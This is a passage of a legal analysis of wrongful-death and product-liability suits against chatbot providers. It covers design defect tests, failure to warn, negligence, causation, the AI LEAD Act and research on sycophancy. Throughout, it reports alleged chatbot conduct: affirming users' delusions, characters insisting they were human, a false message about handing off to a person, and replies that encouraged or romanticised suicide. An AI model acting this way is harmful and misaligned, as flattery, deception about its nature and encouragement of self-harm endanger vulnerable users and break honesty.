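The coordinated California cases are officially titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In a suit over another suicide, Google makes the related argument that chatbots' dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit,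 Google Says* (2026).

The argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product has some force. Users never receive a copy of the model, OpenAI can change it overnight, and the model generates each reply for one person. But OpenAI offers the same system to millions of people, and no employee tailors the answers as an accountant tailors advice. The widow suing over the Florida State University shooting also points out that OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a product.

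California trial courts have given mixed answers on whether other software is a product. In Jacobs v. Meta (2023), a judge found Facebook more like a service. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (McLaughlin, 2023), a San Diego judge found that merely alleging that the Uber app is a product is enough to start a case. Neither decision binds other judges. The federal judge in the social media litigation considered each disputed feature rather than labeling whole platforms.

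Judging each feature separately seems best for chatbots too, because a missing age check and a dangerous sentence raise different issues. The European Union has avoided much of this dispute by defining software as a product. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026.

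### What an ordinary user expects

Even if a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff must show that it was defective. California's rules on design defects come from Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), in which the state's Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove such a defect.

Under one test, the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Ayanian notes that Adam Raine's parents make this claim about ChatGPT. In 1994 the court limited the test to cases in which everyday experience tells people what to expect. Jurors know that a parked car should not explode, but they may not know how a wheel should behave in a particular crash.

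The test works best for chatbots when the company created the expectation. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human when no handoff took place, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Users need no technical knowledge to expect such a message to be true. Missing age checks may fail the test for a similar reason. Character.AI had a 12+ rating until August 2024, and a parent who saw it would be unlikely to expect sexual conversations.

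A human-like manner is harder to judge, because people who choose a companion chatbot want it to sound human. But Garcia alleges that many characters insisted they were real people, which goes beyond sounding human. Memory is even harder to judge. Users expect a chatbot to remember their preferences, but few could say how its memory should work when a conversation becomes delusional.

The consumer expectations test has an odd effect on claims about flattery. As the press reports more often that chatbots flatter their users, more ordinary people will expect it, which makes it harder to prove that flattery makes the product less safe than they expected. The same could happen with chatbots that continue a conversation when they should end it.

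### Risks, benefits and alternatives

Barker's other test avoids this difficulty. Once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users.

Placing the burden of proof on the company matters a great deal because the company has the test results and usage data. The plaintiff still has to prove that the design caused the injury, which is separate and often harder.

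The table applies the test to five alleged design choices.

| Alleged choice | Benefit the company can claim | Possible alternative | Drawback of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Users enjoy agreement and may feel supported | Train the model to question false or dangerous beliefs | It will sometimes contradict users who are right |
| Memory | Users need not repeat themselves | Keep delusional themes out of later conversations | The chatbot may also lose useful warning signs |
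| Human-like manner | Conversation feels natural and may comfort lonely people | Use a plainer style and forbid claims to be human | Some users will find it cold |
| Missing age checks | Signing up is quick and private | Estimate or verify age | Mistakes, and adults must hand over personal data |
| Not ending a conversation | A distressed user still has someone to write to | Pause, or transfer the user to a trained person | An abrupt ending may feel like rejection |

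Flattery seems the hardest of these to defend when it affirms a user's delusions. A company can defend a warm tone, but telling someone that strangers really are following them has little benefit. Memory is easier to defend because it can also protect people, as when OpenAI's safety summaries carry warning signs forward.

California courts consider whether a safer alternative existed as one factor among several in deciding whether a design is defective. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. Florida, where Garcia and the shooting victim's widow sued, does not. Arnold & Porter, a law firm writing for companies, expects design claims to depend on evidence of feasible alternatives wherever the case is heard.

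The National Law Review article explains why such evidence may be hard to find for a language model. A programmer can usually find the line of code that made a food delivery app malfunction. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that nobody knows at a precise level why a generative system chooses one word over another. If no engineer can say what produced a harmful sentence, a plaintiff may struggle to identify the part that needed changing.

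This difficulty is real but limited. An engineer can test a chatbot's age check or time limit without explaining why the chatbot wrote any particular sentence, just as a car engineer can show that a seat belt would have saved a passenger without explaining every movement in the crash. Even for flattery, comparing whole models may be enough, since the models that Aquilina and colleagues tested differed widely in their tendency to confirm delusions.

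A better objection is that a model released in 2026 does not prove that a company could have built an equally safe one in 2024. The plaintiffs' best evidence would therefore be a safeguard that the company already had and then removed. Arnold & Porter report plaintiffs' allegations that companies either never used safeguards such as firm refusals and automatic disengagement, or withdrew them for business reasons.

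California's rules of evidence also help plaintiffs who persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. Jurors in a strict liability case may hear about safety improvements that a company made after the injury, but plaintiffs can't use this evidence to prove negligence. The safety gains that OpenAI announced in October 2025 and May 2026 could therefore help show that its earlier design was defective. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence for both kinds of claim, unless the company disputes that the change was feasible.

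### What a warning could do

A product can have a sound design and still be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. Under California law, the plaintiff must show that the maker knew of the risk or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The plaintiff must also show that a warning could have prevented the injury.

Knowledge is the easier part to prove in recent cases. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations, so it could hardly deny knowing about that risk afterwards. But the petition in the California cases covers harms from April 2025 onwards. For harms before the acknowledgement, the plaintiffs will need internal documents or published research to show that OpenAI knew of the risk.

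In Garcia, the defendants argued that the mother had not alleged that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's use of technology. Judge Conway knew of no authority that required her to do so. Her allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger was enough. However, a plaintiff who ignored the company's warning would normally lose a failure-to-warn claim.

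What a useful warning would look like depends on the design choice:

- For flattery, the chatbot could tell users that it tends to agree with them even when they are wrong.
- For memory, it could explain that old conversations may influence new ones.
- A human-like chatbot could repeat that it is a machine, though the warning would be worth little if its character then denied it.
- An app without age checks could at least warn parents about sexual content and emotional dependence.
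- In a very long conversation, the warning should appear during the conversation, since nobody remembers the terms of service at message 300.

Arnold & Porter similarly tell their corporate clients that these claims often depend on when, how visibly and how often a warning appears. Companies will also argue that some risks are too obvious to need a warning. That argument is more convincing when the user is an adult asking for a recipe than when the user is fourteen.

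Warnings are a poor safeguard against delusion, because a person who believes the chatbot is sending secret messages may treat the warning as one of them. Courts are also generally unwilling to let a company rely on a warning when it could reasonably have removed the danger.

### A worked example: the crisis detector

Suppose a bereaved family says the provider should have installed a detector for users at risk of suicide. The figures here are illustrative. The provider has 10 million users, of whom 15,000 (0.15%) are at risk. The detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

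| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14,250 | 99,850 | 114,100 |
| Not flagged | 750 | 9,885,150 | 9,885,900 |
| All users | 15,000 | 9,985,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one in eight people the detector flags is at risk. Whether the detector is a reasonable alternative design depends on what happens after it flags someone.

If an alarm only displays a crisis hotline, 99,850 people spend a few seconds on a message they do not need. A company would find it hard to argue that this inconvenience outweighs even a small chance of saving some of the 14,250, although a hotline message may do little for someone who has already dismissed several.

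If an alarm ends the conversation, false alarms will interrupt novelists, nursing students and people grieving for a friend. If *h* is the average harm to a wrongly flagged user and *g* is the average benefit to a user at risk, the design does more good than harm only if 14,250 × *g* is greater than 99,850 × *h*, so *g* must be more than about seven times *h*. Since a life may be at stake, that could easily be true, but only if ending the conversation helps. If it leaves desperate people feeling rejected, *g* could be negative, and the design would be worse than doing nothing.

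If a human reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, the 114,100 alarms require about 19,000 hours of work. If that many arrived every week, the provider would need about 475 full-time reviewers. Calling the police at every alarm would be far worse, because seven in eight visits would be mistakes.

A better design might add a second check before any person sees the conversation. If this check kept 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 12,800 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, which 74 people could handle. But the whole system would then miss 2,175 people at risk instead of 750. These figures are right only if the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes, an optimistic assumption if both use similar technology.

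A plaintiff who asks only for "a detector" has not yet described an alternative design. The plaintiff must also specify what happens when the detector raises an alarm. The easiest proposal to defend will combine a modest response to many alarms with a strong response to a few.

### The same facts under negligence

In a negligence case, the jury would judge the company's conduct rather than the product. A well-known formula from a 1947 federal case compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. The burden of displaying a hotline would probably be small compared with the expected harm, so a company that never considered it would look careless.

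Suppose that the provider tested several detectors, chose the two-stage version for good reasons and recorded them, and that one of the 2,175 people that detector misses then dies. The provider has a good defence to negligence, because a careful company could have made the same choice. Under strict liability, having taken care is in principle no defence. But a jury weighing the design's risks and benefits would look at much the same evidence, so strict liability for design is less strict than it sounds.

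Negligence can also cover conduct that has little to do with design. If the detector repeatedly flagged one user and the staff did nothing, the company may have been careless even if the product worked perfectly. Both the Doe complaint and the widow's suit include a claim of negligent entrustment, which normally applies to someone who hands a dangerous object to a person unfit to use it. Rinkerman explains that in the widow's version, OpenAI could have suspended or restricted the gunman's account but did not.

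Before a jury can consider any of this, the judge must find that the company owed the victim a duty of care. Garcia argued that Character Technologies had a special relationship with her son, but this got little support because the cases on suicide involve places such as hospitals, which physically control their patients. Judge Conway accepted her other argument, that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

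A California judge may be harder to persuade. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a man they had advised. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot, like a pastor, is not a therapist. The families' best reply is that they accuse ChatGPT of encouraging their relatives to die, not just of failing to help them.

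Another argument is that a company takes on a duty by promising safety. Arnold & Porter answer that general statements about caring for users are not enough, and that a plaintiff would need a specific promise that somebody relied on. A promise to alert parents would be a much better basis for such a claim than a blog post about well-being.

Social media plaintiffs have shown that a negligence claim can succeed even if the court doesn't treat the platform as a product. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the strict liability claims but let a negligence claim proceed. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The families suing OpenAI would benefit if courts treated its chatbot as a product, but losing that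 argument would not necessarily end their cases.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the argument over the label by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to do so on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would classify every AI system as a "covered product" and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue in federal court. A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

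1. It failed to take reasonable care over the design.
2. It failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
3. The product did not live up to an express promise.
4. The product was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, however careful the developer had been.

Several of the bill's provisions fit chatbots closely. "Design" would include the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not avoid liability by saying that nobody intended the flattery. Harm would include mental anguish and certain distortions of a person's behaviour, which would help people in the position of the DraftKings plaintiffs. The bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. It would also cancel terms of service that waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit the company's liability.

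Under the bill, strict liability would cover both use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a developer never specifies what its product is for, a court would infer the intended use from the target market and how the product is distributed. A company that offers a general assistant to everyone could therefore find it hard to argue that emotional conversations were outside the product's purpose.

A business that deploys someone else's system would usually be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. However, it would be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

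The bill is less clear about alternative designs. It requires a plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". But this requirement refers to the first ground for liability, lack of reasonable care, and not to the fourth, strict liability. A plaintiff would argue that strict liability claims are therefore exempt, and a developer would reply that Congress cannot have meant the requirement to be so easy to avoid.

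The Senate Judiciary Committee argues in its summary that the bill encourages safe development by holding companies accountable without prescribing the steps they must take. That is an advantage in a field where detailed rules soon become outdated. According to the bill's findings, unpredictable liability is also bad for businesses.

The website Modern Action lists the main objections: the cost of compliance, the vagueness of terms such as "reasonable care", the effect on small developers and the risk that AI companies will prefer other countries. The vagueness complaint is weak for "reasonable care", which courts have applied for well over a century, but stronger for the definition of an AI system, which is so broad that it could include a spreadsheet that ranks suppliers. The worry about small developers also deserves attention, since strict liability would apply to a two-person company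 as fully as to OpenAI.

The bill would not remove the free-speech defence either. Its findings say that it creates liability "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress cannot decide that for the courts, and a judge would still have to distinguish a defective design from an unwelcome idea.

PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as in committee, and there is no sign that it has moved since the Senate referred it there. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Hawley could reintroduce it, but he would need a new partner because Durbin did not seek re-election.

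## How can a death be traced to a conversation?

A family that proves a chatbot was defective or its provider was careless must still prove that the defect or carelessness caused the death.

### The links in the chain

In a negligence case the plaintiff has to establish four things:

1. The company had a duty to take care to protect people in the victim's position.
2. Its conduct actually contributed to the death, which lawyers call cause in fact.
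3. A reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of result.
4. Nobody's independent act intervened in a way that makes it, in the law's eyes, the real cause.

The ordinary test for cause in fact is whether the death would have happened anyway. California's test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the death, which Ayanian traces to Mitchell v. Gonzales (1991). A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so a mental illness and a chatbot can both have caused the same death. But the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed to the death. In Bromme v. Pavitt (1992), which Ayanian also cites, a widower lost part of his case against a doctor because by a certain date his wife's cancer had already left her less than an even chance of survival.

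Foreseeability matters to both duty and causation. Florida's Supreme Court explained in McCain v. Florida Power (1992) that a judge deciding on duty asks whether the defendant created a general "zone of risk", while a jury deciding on causation asks whether the particular injury was a foreseeable result. So when Judge Conway found in Garcia that Character Technologies had a duty of care, she did not find that its app had caused a death.

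The longer someone has talked to a chatbot, the more causal steps a claim over their death may involve. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises the steps that Zane Shamblin's parents allege. They say he started using ChatGPT for homework, it encouraged him to withdraw from other people, isolation made him dependent on it, dependency led to severe depression, and he died after a four-hour conversation that romanticised suicide. If a juror thinks each of four such steps is 80% likely, given the steps before it, the whole sequence is only about 41% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is less than an even chance. The parents would therefore do better to argue that the last conversation was a substantial factor by itself, and to use the earlier months to explain why it affected him so strongly.

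### Suicide and crime as breaks in the chain

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free act that ends everyone else's responsibility. In Scheffer v. Railroad Company (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became insane and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railroad was not liable for his death.

One of the two main exceptions covers hospitals, jails and others that have custody of a person and can physically restrain them. No chatbot company has that kind of control, as Garcia conceded in her case.

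The other exception, set out by a California appeals court in Tate v. Canonica (1960), applies when the defendant's wrong produced the suicidal state of mind. A negligent party can be liable if the negligence left someone unable to control a suicidal impulse, but a suicide by someone who understood the act and could have refrained from it breaks the chain of causation. The court was less demanding when the defendant had meant to cause serious mental distress. That may be one reason Shamblin's parents also accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding suicide, although it will be hard to show that anyone at the company intended this.

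A third party's crime also normally breaks the chain of causation, unless the risk of such conduct is what made the defendant's actions careless. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest encouraged reckless driving.

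Thirteen years later, a California appeals court rejected the suit over Ozzy Osbourne's song, partly because a recording made years earlier was unlike the station's live urging of particular listeners. A chatbot answers one person in real time, which makes it much closer to the radio station.

### Garcia and the last message

*Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) recounts Garcia's then-untested allegations. Her son began using Character.AI in April 2023. Within a couple of months he was addicted to it, was spending more time alone in his room and had left a school basketball team. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised a character based on Daenerys Targaryen that he would come home to her. When he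 asked what would happen if he came home right now, the character urged him to, and he died that day.

The timing is strong evidence, but the words are ambiguous. "Come home" could mean returning to the app or dying, and Garcia would have had to show from the earlier conversations that it also meant dying. The company could have pointed to his diagnosis or the loss of his phone as other explanations. Garcia could have replied that the app had brought on the decline that led to both.

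Besides raising the free-speech and product defences, Character Technologies argued that it had no special relationship with the boy and so no duty to prevent his suicide. Earlier events at Google supported Garcia's case that the harm was foreseeable. The company's founders had wanted to release an earlier conversational model while they worked there, but Google refused in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees feared that users would "ascribe too much meaning to the text". This suggests that people in the industry knew of the general risk before Character.AI existed. No jury considered the arguments or evidence, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as reported in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

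### Raine and the defence of prior illness

Adam Raine also began using ChatGPT for homework. His parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of their son's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They say ChatGPT was helping him plan his death by April 2025, and that his death was predictable.

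OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT." Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's two grounds: Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also blamed misuse, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company's point that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

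The argument from prior illness is serious if it means Adam would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, but much weaker if it means only that he was fragile. Someone who carelessly injures a person with brittle bones must pay for the broken bones, and courts apply the same principle to mental vulnerability. Adam's history can also help his parents' case, since he had lived with these thoughts for years and died within months of confiding in a chatbot.

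Other families do not face this defence in the same form. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced a suit in October over the death of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If this is right, it removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause, because teenagers can hide a great deal from their families.

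Misuse is OpenAI's least convincing defence. In California, misuse of a product defeats a claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI wrote a rule against using its chatbot for suicide and trained the chatbot to recommend crisis lines, so it plainly foresaw that suicidal people would use it. The rule is unlikely to deter someone who expects to die, and a minor in California can usually cancel the contract that contains it. But jurors can divide responsibility by percentages, so evidence about Adam's conduct might reduce the damages even if it did not defeat the claim.

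### One delusion, two deaths

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A bank acting for Adams's estate sued in a California state court, and Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in San Francisco.

Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy, agreed that enemies had put computer chips in his brain and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* notes that her complaint also mentions his 2018 divorce and struggles with alcohol, which OpenAI could use as it used Adam Raine's history.

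OpenAI has so far answered the federal suit on procedural grounds, asking the judge to dismiss or pause it because the state case covered much the same ground. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He decided only that both cases could proceed at once. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT caused either death or whether OpenAI was liable, though headlines such as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* make the ruling sound like a defeat on the substance.

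His reason for keeping the cases apart does bear on causation. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. Adams's estate has to overcome the fact that somebody else killed her, but it can say that she never used the product, accepted its terms or misused it. Soelberg's estate has to overcome his own decision to die. Both will probably argue that a man acting on a delusion was not choosing freely enough to break the chain of causation. That argument is stronger the sicker he was, provided they can also show that ChatGPT made him worse.

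### The Florida State University shooting

The accused gunman in the April 2025 shooting, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months about guns, mass shootings and fascism, and that its answers helped him plan the shooting. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that she argues in her suit that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

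In public, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had provided only publicly available information, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*. In court, it denies that the harm was foreseeable and that it had any duty to warn, Law360 reported.

The point about public information concerns cause in fact. If a search engine would have supplied the same facts in a minute, a refusal by ChatGPT might have changed nothing. This does not answer Joshi's complaint that the company failed to alert anyone, since a search engine would not have received months of confidences. But that complaint depends on a longer chain of causation, because she would have to show that a proper system would have picked out Ikner, that someone would have called the police, and that the police would have had grounds to act in time.

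A planned attack is the traditional example of a crime that breaks the chain of causation. Soelberg allegedly killed because of what ChatGPT led him to believe. Joshi's case, insofar as it concerns practical information, is closer to a suit against a shop that sold a map to a murderer. To make it more like the radio contest case, she would need conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged violence or the plan was unmistakable.

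### What chat logs and safety flags can prove

Lawyers in older suicide cases had to reconstruct what people had said to one another, but a chatbot's provider may have a timestamped record of every message. These logs can prove what the user disclosed, what the chatbot replied, and how long before the death it replied. They cannot show how the user understood a reply, what happened outside the conversation, or what the user would have done if the reply had been different.

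In Massachusetts, a conviction for involuntary manslaughter depended on a single instruction given by phone. Michelle Carter, aged 17, had been urging her boyfriend by text message to kill himself. He began an attempt and stopped, and she told him by phone to go on. The trial judge found that by stopping he had broken the chain of causation from her earlier messages, and convicted her because of the later instruction. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. Nobody had recorded the call, so the prosecution relied on a message in which Carter later described it to a friend, whereas a chatbot's log would have contained the instruction itself.

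Message totals can mislead. The Raines count 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, and OpenAI counts more than 100 times that it gave a referral to help, but a referral may mention suicide, so the same message could appear in both totals. A hundred good replies do not make up for one that helps somebody to die. Jurors will need to read the messages in order, especially those at the end.

OpenAI has used the same kind of count in defending lawsuits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company counts over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT in her conversations and over 500 suggestions that she see a professional. These figures help OpenAI on the question of what ChatGPT contributed to the attack, but they may hurt it on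 foreseeability, because 1,800 refusals suggest that ChatGPT treated at least that many of her prompts as unacceptable. A federal judge has declined to keep the conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, so outsiders should be able to check whether either side is quoting selectively.

An internal safety flag proves only that a classifier's score crossed a threshold, possibly by mistake, and not that anyone at the company knew about the user. It is much more damaging to the company if an employee read the conversation and did nothing. Even then, the flag must match the harm, because a warning about one kind of danger is little evidence that the company should have foreseen another.

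### Does a chatbot company have a duty to warn?

The best-known duty to warn comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). A patient told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The judges wrote that confidentiality ends when the public is in danger.

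Later decisions kept the duty narrow. In 1980 the same court held that a county that released a young offender had no duty to warn a neighbourhood about his threat to kill an unnamed child there. An appeals court had already held in 1978 that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn parents that their daughter might kill herself. These rulings are a problem for Joshi because the shooter's victims were members of the public, and for the Raines because their son threatened nobody else. Florida law is even less favourable to plaintiffs. One of the state's appeals courts declined to follow Tarasoff in 1991, although the legislature later required some mental health professionals to report specific threats to the police.

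OpenAI denies that it is in a therapist's position. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported dozens of motions in September. On 7 December, according to Bot Mutiny, the company told the court that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. A therapist has training, a limited number of patients and a professional relationship with each, whereas OpenAI has over a billion users and its staff never see most conversations. A duty to report every alarming message would mostly produce false alarms, and might discourage troubled people from confiding in anyone.

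These objections are much weaker when a person at the company has read the conversation and can tell who is in danger. The woman suing in Doe v. OpenAI alleges that this happened. She says that ChatGPT fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and produced false clinical reports, which he sent to her family and colleagues. According to her complaint, an automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 under the heading "Mass Casualty Weapons", and a human reviewer restored it the next day, although the logs named people he was targeting. She also says that she submitted a notice of abuse and that OpenAI did nothing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* also reports her claim that the company warned none of the people named in the logs.

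Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he was later released from a mental health facility. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The woman sued the next day. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the company to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

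The court issued this temporary order before anyone had tested the evidence, and it did not hold that OpenAI had a duty to warn or had caused any harm. The order also required little of OpenAI, which had already suspended the account. Still, it points to a remedy that fits chatbots better than Tarasoff's. A therapist who hears a threat can mainly warn someone or try to have the patient detained. A chatbot provider can also cut off the user's access within seconds, without revealing anything to the police, though a determined user may open another account or switch to another chatbot. A court can order this while the potential victim is still alive, without anyone having to prove what caused a death.

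### Research on chatbots in general

Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether something can cause a kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused this plaintiff's harm). Experiments and population studies mostly address general causation.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the largest trial of everyday chatbot use. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine groups for four weeks. Participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

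The versions differed only modestly. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness while tending to lower dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and socialised less, and this finding attracted the most attention. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

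Experiments give clearer evidence on a narrower question, whether a chatbot's flattery changes its user's judgment. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot more highly and were more willing to use it again. Because participants were randomly assigned to flattering or non-flattering replies, the replies must have caused the difference. This undermines any claim that a chatbot merely reflects what its user already believes, although unwillingness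 to make amends is a much less serious effect than psychosis or suicide.

Studies from 2026 look at illness more directly but cannot establish cause. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people by Perlis and colleagues, found that daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. A single survey cannot show which came first. In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, for instance by reinforcing delusions. That count is too low to serve as an estimate of how common the problem is, because staff had no routine reason to ask about chatbots or record the answers. The records also cannot show how those patients would have fared without a chatbot.

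### From the average user to one death

American courts have a rule of thumb for applying population studies to a single person. Suppose 100 people out of a large group would fall ill anyway, and exposure to some product raises the number to 130. The product is then responsible for 30 of the 130 cases, so the chance that it caused any one of them is 30/130, or 23%. In general, if the exposed group has *R* times the normal risk, the chance is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which passes 50% only when *R* is greater than 2. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit used this reasoning to reject expert evidence from families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, because the evidence did not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

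No finding in the chatbot research comes near that threshold for suicide. Even if the 30% figure for depression were entirely due to AI, treating odds as a rough measure of risk would give only the 23% in the example. Plaintiffs would lose if they had to rely on statistics alone.

Families don't necessarily need statistics to link a death to a chatbot. The families in the drug case needed them because a birth defect looks the same whatever caused it. A conversation leaves a record of the alleged cause, and its content may connect it with the death in detail, as when a user repeats a delusion that first appeared in the chatbot's reply. An average can also hide a severe effect on a few people. If a chatbot comforts a thousand users and destabilises one, a survey may find that it does more good than harm, but that wouldn't rule out the harm to that one user.

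General research still matters in court. A company's expert will say that suicidal people seek out chatbots, and a family's expert needs evidence that chatbots can also influence their users. The flattery experiments provide some of that evidence. But the experts will have to connect it to the person who died, using the logs, medical records and testimony from people who knew them. Jurors will have to decide what that person would have done if the chatbot had answered differently.

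## What have the lawsuits achieved so far?

A family that sues a chatbot company over a death may want compensation, a safer product, and a ruling that establishes what the law requires of every company. These aims can conflict, because a settlement may bring the family money years before a trial would but ends the case before a jury decides anything. By early December 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death, and the only families known to have settled had sued over Character.AI.

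### The Character.AI settlements

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed "in principle" to settle with several families, meaning the two sides had accepted the main terms but had not yet completed a final agreement. The cases came from parents in Colorado, Florida, New York and Texas, according to MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026). A CNN report reprinted as Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) puts the number of cases at five, including Megan Garcia's. Calvert's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) lists the defendants likely to be settling as Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Garcia's case ended in dismissal in October 2026, according to Jones's *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy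 Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026).

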